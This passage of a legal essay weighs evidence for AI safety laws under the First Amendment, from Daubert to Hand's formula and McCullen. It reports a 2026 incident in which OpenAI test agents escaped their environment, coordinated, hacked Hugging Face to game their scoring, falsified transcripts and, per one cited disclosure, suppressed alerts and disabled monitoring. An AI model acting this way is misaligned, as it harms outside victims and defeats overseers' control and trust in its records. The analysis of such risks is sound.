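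A forecast that explains how the harm would happen avoids this problem, but an explanation alone is not enough. Florida's accountancy board had one in *Edenfield* and still lost. The better forecasts also include steps that someone can observe. Righetti, for example, would count AI as a capable laboratory coach if a randomized trial showed that its help enabled an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

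However, the state would have to respect that condition. The Active Site trial did not find such an effect with models from mid-2025, and it used novices and different tasks. The state would be misusing Righetti's work if it cited his 1 percent as today's risk. It could argue that newer models are more capable and may soon meet the condition, but a newer trial would make its position much stronger. The developer could also cite *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that found research on the subject immature and often speculative but that predates both the trial and Righetti's model.

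Legislators could make their own forecasts easier to test by stating in advance what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on AI risk. A legislature that included such questions in its findings would be better able to answer a developer who later claimed that the danger had passed.

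A forecast can also help show that a law would work, but only if it covers the measures that law requires. In the July 2025 study, experts put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is useful evidence for requiring those two measures together, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of publishing a safety framework.

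### Do the rules for expert witnesses apply?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the parents of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court held that federal judges must check that scientific testimony is reliable before admitting it. They may consider whether the expert's theory or method is testable, peer-reviewed, and generally accepted in the field, as well as the method's error rate and the standards that control its use. *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to all expert testimony.

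A forecaster of AI catastrophe would do badly on some of these factors because forecasting has no known error rate for catastrophes and experts disagree on the answer. Righetti's model would do better than a survey because it went through double-blind peer review and researchers can test several of its steps.

But *Daubert* interprets the rules of evidence for federal courts, and those rules do not govern legislatures. Lawmakers may listen to anyone they like, and a judge who excluded each legislative witness under *Daubert* would come close to reweighing the evidence, which *Turner* forbids. A state could probably also offer a survey only to show what legislators had read, without asking the court to accept its forecasts as correct.

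If the state called a forecaster to testify at trial that catastrophe is likely, *Daubert* would require the state to show that the forecaster's methods were reliable. Judges tend to apply this test less strictly when there is no jury to mislead, and at the preliminary injunction stage they often consider evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. Even so, if the state's whole defense depended on one forecaster's testimony, the judge could exclude that testimony before reaching the First Amendment question.

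A judge might also borrow *Daubert*'s reasoning when deciding whether a legislature's inference was reasonable. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, saying that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert," meaning the expert's unsupported word. A developer would argue that predicting an epidemic from a virology test is at least as big a leap as inferring the cause of the electrician's cancer from those mice. The state would have to support its prediction with evidence about the steps in between.

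## What do AI incidents and developers' own test results prove?

To support its forecast, a state needs evidence of what AI models have done and can do now. It can draw on public databases of AI incidents, investigations of single incidents, tests of models' capabilities, controlled trials of how much models help people, and statements by the companies that build them. No publicly known event involving a frontier model has reached SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The state therefore has to infer a larger harm from each result, and a developer will attack the weakest step in that inference.

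### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies largely on news reports, which anyone can submit. Editors decide whether each report describes harm or near harm from an AI system and group reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news.

A state can use these databases to show that people misuse AI and that AI systems fail. That would be more than Florida's accountancy board showed in *Edenfield*. But the databases count incidents without measuring how often they occur per use. If a database gains 200 entries one year and 400 the next, while people's use of AI triples, the number of incidents per use has fallen by a third.

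Even that calculation assumes that the database recorded the same share of incidents in both years, which is unlikely. Journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it, companies have little reason to publicize their failures, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. The government had a better number in *Turner II* because the FCC had surveyed broadcasters and knew what share of the stations that answered had been dropped or refused by cable systems. Mandatory reports like those under SB 53 should reveal some events that journalists miss, but they won't show how many uses of AI went well.

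The counts are also weak evidence about whether a catastrophe is possible. A thousand frauds committed with deepfakes would not make an epidemic more likely, because making a virus takes different skills and materials. The AI Incident Database includes the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. That software had nothing in common with a frontier model. An incident is better evidence of catastrophic risk if it involves a failure that could be a step toward a catastrophe, but a court would need much more detail about it than a news story usually contains.

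### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

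OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI had first said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. A database entry based on OpenAI's first account would have recorded the wrong main motive.

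Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. This may be the most useful fact about the breach for a state, because it undercuts the assumption that a developer would notice a loss of control and stop it.

When California's legislators voted on SB 53, their evidence about loss of control came from research settings. The later breach had a real victim, and no human had told the agents to attack it. It matches two kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. California would have to persuade a court to consider evidence that appeared after the vote, but its case would no longer rest only on theory.

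The breach was still far from a catastrophe. To connect them, California would need evidence for at least three further steps:

- Agents would have to attack something whose failure could kill people or destroy a great deal of property, such as a hospital or a power grid. These agents were interested in a test score.
- They would have to do serious damage once inside. Getting into a company's servers is different from controlling physical equipment.
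- Defenders would have to fail to stop them in time. OpenAI missed the attack, but Hugging Face noticed it and told OpenAI.

A developer would add that the main model involved was unreleased and that OpenAI itself called it "highly-persistent." That would be a good answer to a claim about products on the market, but it would carry less weight against SB 53's rules on internal use, since a model can apparently attack outsiders before its release.

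The investigation had limits that a developer's lawyers would raise. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the investigation's scope. Redwood researcher Greenblatt notes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the team did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the attackers got. To get through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, the team relied heavily on AI agents that it said were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

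OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from METR's report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits to run experiments with AI models. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. These weaknesses matter, but a judge should still give the report far more weight than a news story, because the investigators read what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave. The state could use the report to prove how the agents behaved, but not how much damage they did.

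The state should also separate METR's findings from its staff's opinions. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get. A court would treat that prediction like the forecasts of other experts.

### California's claim that the breach was foreseeable

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.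 Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that the state wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them.

California made these allegations "based on information and belief," and no court has ruled on them. If California wins, it will have proved only that a company could have foreseen a break-in like this one, which is much easier than proving that a legislature can foresee mass deaths. A ruling for California would still help a state defend an AI safety law, because a judge would have found at least one kind of AI failure predictable enough to require precautions.

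OpenAI's response could also help the state. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state defending a law that covers every large developer could quote him to show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents." The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Four nonprofits that sued the industry in November wrote that companies were reportedly investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models had acted without human intervention. Counting only successful break-ins gives a very different total from also counting events such as an agent bypassing a paywall, so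 a court should ask how "incident" is defined before relying on any of these numbers.

### Tests on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these simulations, which used a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

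The AI Security Institute's next test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), used a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the company's GPT-6 Astra did so on 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

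The conditions favored the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. It has also acknowledged that its simulations lack the defensive software of a well-protected real network and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

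To predict a catastrophe from this test, the state would first have to show that criminals could use a model this capable without its safeguards. They might bypass the safeguards, steal the model, or wait for an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. But it cautioned that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

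The state would also need evidence that the model could beat defenders on a real network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The state could cite that improvement, but a developer could point out that neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite."

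The last step is from a break-in to mass harm, which the state could support with a historical example. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The two sides would dispute how much of that kind of loss is property damage under SB 53. The state would find it harder to give an example of a cyberattack that killed more than 50 people.

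A developer should not assume that real events will always be milder than tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the institute's hardest network, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, and a stronger model did most of the rest. But the test measured what a model could do alone, while hundreds of agents cooperated in the July attack.

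### Biological thresholds and a laboratory trial

Developers also publish their own judgments of how dangerous their models are in system cards. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

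A state would cite the first judgment, and a developer would cite the second. Both have the same weakness as evidence, because Anthropic wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. The thresholds are also meant to help a company decide which precautions to take, so a company may treat a model as dangerous even when tests have only failed to rule out the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it said that it had not determined whether the model required them.

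The Active Site laboratory trial, which included models from the Opus 4 series, found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies' safety filters were off, so a developer could argue that even unrestricted models gave no significant benefit.

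This trial is the best evidence a developer has on biological weapons, but only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, which limits what it can prove. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, and less than 7 percent did. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it, so the finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI made no difference.

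Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. The novices with AI completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked at a higher rate. In growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

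The models often gave the novices incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. A legislature that relied only on computer-based tests would therefore probably overestimate how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory.

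The trial tested only part of what an attack would require. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, and the virus they tried to make was a harmless one researchers use to deliver genes. An attacker would have to do all of this with a dangerous pathogen, avoid the police, and release the pathogen in a way that infected many people. The trial also involved only novices, so it did not measure how much AI would help someone with a biology degree.

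Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The state would stress that the models in the trial are now more than a year old. But Anthropic's judgment about Opus 5.5 does not prove that a novice would do better with that model, since nobody has published a similar trial of it. Given this evidence, a judge applying *Turner II* could reasonably let a legislature require reports about biological risks, but it would be much weaker support for a finding that current models *will* enable novices to build weapons.

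### When companies warn about their own products

Lawyers often call a damaging statement by the other side an "admission against interest," a phrase that mixes two federal rules of evidence. Under Rule 801, a litigant may use an opponent's own statement against it, even if the statement did not seem damaging at the time. When a speaker cannot testify, Rule 804 lets a court consider a statement so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true.

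If OpenAI challenged a safety law in federal court, the state could quote OpenAI's warnings under the first rule, but not Anthropic's. It could still show that legislators had read Anthropic's warnings. The reasoning behind the second rule explains why either company's warnings might persuade a judge. People tend to believe a business that says its product could kill them, because a business normally has no reason to say so.

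A developer would reply that such warnings are often precautionary. OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's statement means that it lacked proof that Astra was below the threshold. Treating the statement as an admission that Astra had reached the threshold could also discourage companies from publishing their doubts.

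The other common reply is that the warnings are promotional. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also advertises its power to investors and customers, and it may want regulations that its smaller competitors cannot afford. This is plausible for a speech about the future of humanity, but less so for a company's report that its own agents hacked somebody. A developer would also have trouble making this argument about its own warnings, because SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

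On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face breach and lists other incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs also cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The companies may soon have to explain what they meant by those warnings.

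Companies that stand by their leaders' warnings will help any state that has to prove its fears are reasonable. The warnings will be less useful as evidence if the companies say their leaders were describing remote possibilities. Their best answer is probably that the leaders were talking about future systems and that careful development can prevent the harm. That answer might defeat a suit to stop development, but it would also give a state a good reason to ask how careful each company is being.

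A developer's specific admission is stronger evidence than a general warning. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A judge can ask when that happened, how OpenAI found out and whether it has fixed the problem. A judge has no comparable facts to check in a statement that AI might end civilization, and most people who make such statements are forecasting, which they may do no better than other experts.

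The internal cable industry documents in *Turner II* were more persuasive than most of what AI companies have said in public, because executives at Viacom and Storer were instructing their own staff, not trying to impress Congress. The instructions also explained why operators had already dropped many stations, a fact that other evidence confirmed. California may be able to obtain similar documents from OpenAI in its lawsuit. Messages from engineers warning executives that the test environment was unsafe would be strong evidence of what the company believed before the breach. But if the messages showed executives privately dismissing dangers they had described in public, other developers would use them to argue that the industry's warnings were marketing.

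## Does a graver harm reduce the probability the government must show?

A judge might conclude from the evidence of incidents and tests that an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely. California would then argue that a small chance of many deaths can justify a law just as well as a large chance of a few deaths can. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, made the best-known version of this argument.

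### From a sunken barge to the Communist Party

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the company responsible for the barge shared the blame. He wrote that its duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury this would cause (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

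B < P × L.

Hand held the company partly responsible because the harbor was crowded and keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a fair requirement.

Three years later, Hand applied similar reasoning to speech. A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organize a group that did. The leaders had not attempted a revolt. Under the Supreme Court's test at the time, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger." In *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950), Hand interpreted this to mean that courts must ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability, justifies" the restriction needed to avoid the danger. Gravity corresponds to L in the barge case, and the loss of free speech corresponds to B.

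Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" where earlier judges had referred to a danger's remoteness. He thought it irrational to tolerate a future harm that we would prevent if it were immediate and equally probable. Delay mattered to him only because events might intervene and because predictions about the more distant future are less reliable. A state worried about models that nobody has built yet would cite his argument against tolerating future harms, while a developer would cite his reasons why delay matters.

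Hand gave no number for the probability. He described the party's thousands of disciplined members, the spread of Communism in Europe and the Berlin blockade, and said he did not see how anyone could ask for a more probable danger short of the eve of war. Much of this evidence showed that war with the Soviet Union was possible, not that American Communists could overthrow the government.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, 6–2. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula and said the government need not wait until a "putsch" is about to begin. He also rejected "probability of success" as the criterion, reasoning that even a doomed revolt would do serious damage. That changed the harm from an overthrow to an attempted overthrow, which is more likely but less grave. Vinson still stressed the importance of a society's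 survival, so he seems to have combined the gravity of a successful revolution with the probability of an attempt. A state could make the same mistake by combining the death toll of a pandemic with the probability that somebody will ask a chatbot about viruses.

Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* but refused to apply the "clear and present danger" test. He wrote that judges would have to predict world events that baffle foreign offices, and that their answers would reflect only their own political preferences. A state would cite this as a reason to leave forecasts of AI catastrophe to legislators. The developer could reply that Jackson wanted to drop the test only for organized conspiracies and keep it for ordinary speakers.

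### What replaced the formula

The Court abandoned this approach to advocacy in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for speeches at a rally. The Court reversed his conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Court did not expressly overrule *Dennis*, but Hand's formula no longer decides such cases.

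Under *Brandenburg*, a graver harm does not make up for a missing element. The First Amendment generally protects a speaker who argues that a revolution will someday be necessary, however many people it would kill, but not one who successfully urges an angry crowd to smash a shop window right now.

Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, notes that this is unusual because American regulators can normally act whenever the benefits justify the costs. In the published article, he concludes that the stricter rule was probably worth its costs from 1960 to 2001, but that it is fair to question whether it still is, especially for terrorist recruitment.

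Hand may not have liked his own formula much either. According to *Dennis v. United States*, a University of Baltimore teaching page on the case, he still privately preferred the more protective approach of his 1917 *Masses* opinion but felt bound by the Supreme Court's later decisions. In *Masses* he had looked mainly at whether a speaker's words urged people to break the law, which a judge can decide without forecasting anything.

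*Brandenburg* does not fit most AI safety laws well. A model that outputs instructions for growing a virus is not urging anyone to commit a crime, and a developer that publishes a safety framework is doing neither. A state could therefore argue that Hand's formula still has a role outside incitement, and two cases from the 1970s give that argument some support.

### A murder trial and the hydrogen bomb

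In October 1975 police in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, found six members of one family murdered. A state judge barred the press from reporting the suspect's confessions until the court had chosen a jury. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court quoted Hand's formula and then reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger had little doubt that publicity can gravely harm a trial, but he found that nobody had shown the probability of that harm with the certainty the Court requires for a prior restraint. He called the trial judge's conclusion about how jurors would react "of necessity speculative." He also doubted that the order would have worked, because rumors travel quickly in a small town.

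An AI developer would cite *Nebraska Press* to show that a court can quote Hand's formula and still require separate proof of probability. The state would answer that the case involved a prior restraint, which courts review more strictly than almost any other limit on speech.

Three years later the government did win a prior restraint, against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." The government said the article contained restricted information about nuclear weapons, and the magazine said the information was already public. Both sides filed statements from distinguished experts, and federal district judge Robert Warren decided against appointing his own panel because he thought it would only add opinions.

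In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster, and he granted a preliminary injunction because of what he called the "disparity of risk." He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

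Warren's opinion is the closest precedent for a state that wants to restrict instructions for a catastrophic weapon. It mentions biology because the Federation of American Scientists had warned him that recombinant DNA research might someday produce means of destruction that nobody should publish. But he had evidence mainly that the article could speed up a weapons program. He never estimated how likely a faster program was to lead to nuclear war, though the disparity of risk depended on that war. His order also applied a specific federal statute to a description of an existing weapon.

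The case ended without a ruling from a higher court. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the magazine asked Warren to reconsider because it believed "the secret is out." The government gave up after other publications printed the secret, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. No nuclear war followed, but years without a rare disaster prove little about how likely it was, as with epidemics.

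### Two forecasts a hundredfold apart

SB 53's threshold for property damage, $1 billion, can serve as L in Hand's formula. Suppose the state's expert puts the annual probability of such an incident at 1 percent and the developer's expert puts it at 0.01 percent. Both probabilities are invented, but published estimates of AI risk differ by at least as much. Suppose also that the law would prevent one incident in ten.

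| | State's expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expected loss the law prevents | $1 million | $10,000 |

If the law costs developers $300,000 a year, its expected benefit exceeds its cost under the first forecast but not the second. It breaks even at an annual probability of 0.3 percent, which lies between the two. Accountants could probably estimate the cost of compliance to within a factor of two or three, and the statute specifies the size of the loss. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the probability, which the two sides dispute most, and on the share of incidents the law would prevent, which nobody has measured. The formula also needs a dollar value for the burden on speech. Hand thought judges had to compare such interests "qualitatively," which is sensible but gives up much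 of the precision the formula seems to offer.

The state could also change the result without any new evidence about probability, because the $1 billion figure is only a minimum. If the state described a catastrophe that did $100 billion in damage, the developer's 0.01 percent would produce an expected loss of $10 million, the same as the state's 1 percent did at $1 billion. Describing a disaster a hundred times larger is much easier than proving that one is a hundred times more likely, although larger disasters are usually less likely.

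Valuing the eight billion lives lost in human extinction at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 million. If the loss is unlimited, as some people would say, the expected cost is unlimited at any probability above zero. The formula would then justify any restriction that reduced the risk at all, including a ban on discussing AI.

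Multiplying a small probability by an unlimited loss would also justify the opposite policy. Somebody could argue that a ban on publishing AI research would slightly raise the chance of extinction by keeping safety researchers from discovering a fatal flaw. When the possible loss is unlimited on both sides, a judge cannot use this arithmetic to choose between them.

### Cost-benefit analysis, precaution and Kogan's objection

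Richard Posner, a law professor who was also a federal appeals judge, tried to make Hand's formula more complete in a 1986 article. He proposed that the government may restrict speech if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ,

where V is the value of the speech lost and E is the cost of legal mistakes, such as suppressing harmless speech while trying to stop harmful speech. The harm would come n years from now, and i is a discount rate that makes distant losses count for less. At a rate of 3 percent, a loss 50 years away would count for about 23 percent of its size. Hand would probably have objected, since he thought a distant harm mattered as much as an immediate one if it was equally probable.

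Posner's E is a useful addition for AI laws, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some students and vaccine researchers. But his formula depends on the same disputed probability as Hand's.

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that lawmakers don't need a precise probability. When a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can measure, lawmakers can follow a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson notes that governments have already acted on risks they could not calculate precisely, such as pandemics and climate change.

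He also thinks experts can roughly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into three parts: someone builds AI far more capable than humans, its goals conflict with ours, and it destroys or displaces us. They can look for precedents for each part and multiply the probabilities. This is more informative than a single guess, but the errors multiply too. If two experts differ by a factor of five on each part, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 125.

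Tokson addresses policymakers, who may regulate most products without proving much to a judge, and the article does not discuss the First Amendment. Maximin is harder to defend when a law restricts speech, because censorship has a worst case too. A government with the power to suppress dangerous information might use it to hide its own failures, including failures to control AI. Sunstein makes a similar objection in *Laws of Fear*, that precautions in general create dangers of their own. He rejects the broad Precautionary Principle but keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. That principle would help a state only if the state had already shown that its risk was among the most serious.

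In *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, the law professor Frederick Schauer observes that many free speech disputes are really about causation. Sometimes causation is obvious, as when burning a cross beside a Black family's home frightens them. In other cases it is the main issue, as in Schauer's example of whether publishing instructions for a bomb makes bombings more likely. An AI model's answer to a question about weapons raises the same issue. The government does not have to show that every such answer leads to an attack, but it should be able to show that the answers raise the chance of one. A precautionary rule would let it act while that was still in doubt, but First Amendment law usually resolves such doubt against the government.

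Kogan's *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* (2025) reaches the conclusion least favorable to the state. Kogan argues that the First Amendment protects the outputs of advanced AI systems in many important cases, and that these systems are unlikely to pose enough risk to justify overriding that protection. In Kogan's view, the Constitution usefully prevents unnecessary regulation of "speculative risks" and so preserves the benefits of new technology.

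*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) disputes the first part of this argument. Kogan's point about risk is strongest against a law that limits model outputs because of a fear of extinction. It is weaker against SB 53, because an attack that would seriously injure 51 people meets that law's definition of catastrophe. Kogan also wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach made some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe less speculative, though it did not show that extinction was likely.

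### Where gravity counts under intermediate scrutiny

In practice, a court applying intermediate scrutiny checks only whether the government's interest is important enough to pass. Preventing 50 deaths and preventing 50 million both pass, and the larger number doesn't reduce what the state must prove on the other parts of the test. A state might argue that the test already works like Hand's formula, because courts consider how important the interest is. Chief Justice Earl Warren came close to this in *O'Brien* when he wrote that a strong enough interest can justify an incidental limit on speech.

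The *Turner I* requirement that the harm be real is separate from how grave the harm would be. In *Shrink Missouri*, the Court said the amount of evidence a government needs varies with the novelty and plausibility of its justification, and it did not mention the gravity of the harm. California's interest in protecting children did not make up for its weak proof that violent video games harm them, though the Court applied strict scrutiny in that case.

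The state's best precedent is *TikTok*, in which the Court upheld a law against a serious threat without asking how likely the threat was. But the government had evidence for each step of its prediction, and the Court did not say that the government needs less proof when the threat is worse.

These cases are easier to reconcile if courts distinguish a low probability from weak evidence. Suppose engineers measure the cracks in a dam and calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will fail this year. The dam will probably stand for centuries, but the engineers can prove that the danger is real. A witness who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent but cannot explain why has offered only conjecture, even though the number is much higher. *Edenfield* and *Turner I* require the state to offer more than conjecture, but they don't set a minimum probability.

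On this reading, a grave harm can make up for a low probability but not for missing evidence. The state would first need evidence for each step from a model's abilities to mass harm. A court could then reasonably accept a smaller chance of a pandemic than of a broken window. The gravity of the harm could also matter when the court decides whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary, since a worse harm may make a heavier burden necessary.

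*Turner II* lets a legislature choose between reasonable predictions, so California would not have to prove, as it would under Hand's formula, that the annual probability is above 0.3 percent or any other break-even point. It would have to show that legislators could reasonably infer a real risk from the evidence. But where the evidence leaves a step in doubt, as the Active Site trial did for novices in the laboratory, a higher predicted death toll would not resolve that doubt.

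## Must a legislature try milder rules first?

A worse harm can make a heavier burden on speech necessary, but not if a lighter burden would prevent the same harm. A developer challenging an AI law will therefore name a milder rule and ask why the state did not use it. The Supreme Court's cases seem to conflict on how good the state's answer must be.

### The evidence in *McCullen*

In 2007 Massachusetts made it a crime to stand on a public street or sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, exit or driveway. Before then, Eleanor McCullen stood outside the Boston clinic, talked quietly with women as they arrived and offered them help with alternatives to abortion. Under the new law she often could not tell patients from passersby before they crossed the painted line marking the zone, and she had to end any conversation at that line.

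In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a Massachusetts law creating buffer zones around abortion clinics was invalid. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, considered the law content-neutral and accepted that it served real interests in safety and clinic access. Massachusetts lost because its evidence was inadequate. Its record of crowding came mainly from the Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, but the law created zones around every clinic in the state. The state said it had already tried prosecutions and injunctions, but it could not identify one prosecution in at least 17 years, and the last injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s.

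Other places had managed with milder rules, and nobody could name another state with fixed buffer zones. About a dozen states had laws like the federal law against blocking or threatening clinic patients. New York City also prohibited following and harassing people within 15 feet of a clinic, and some localities let the police order a crowd to disperse.

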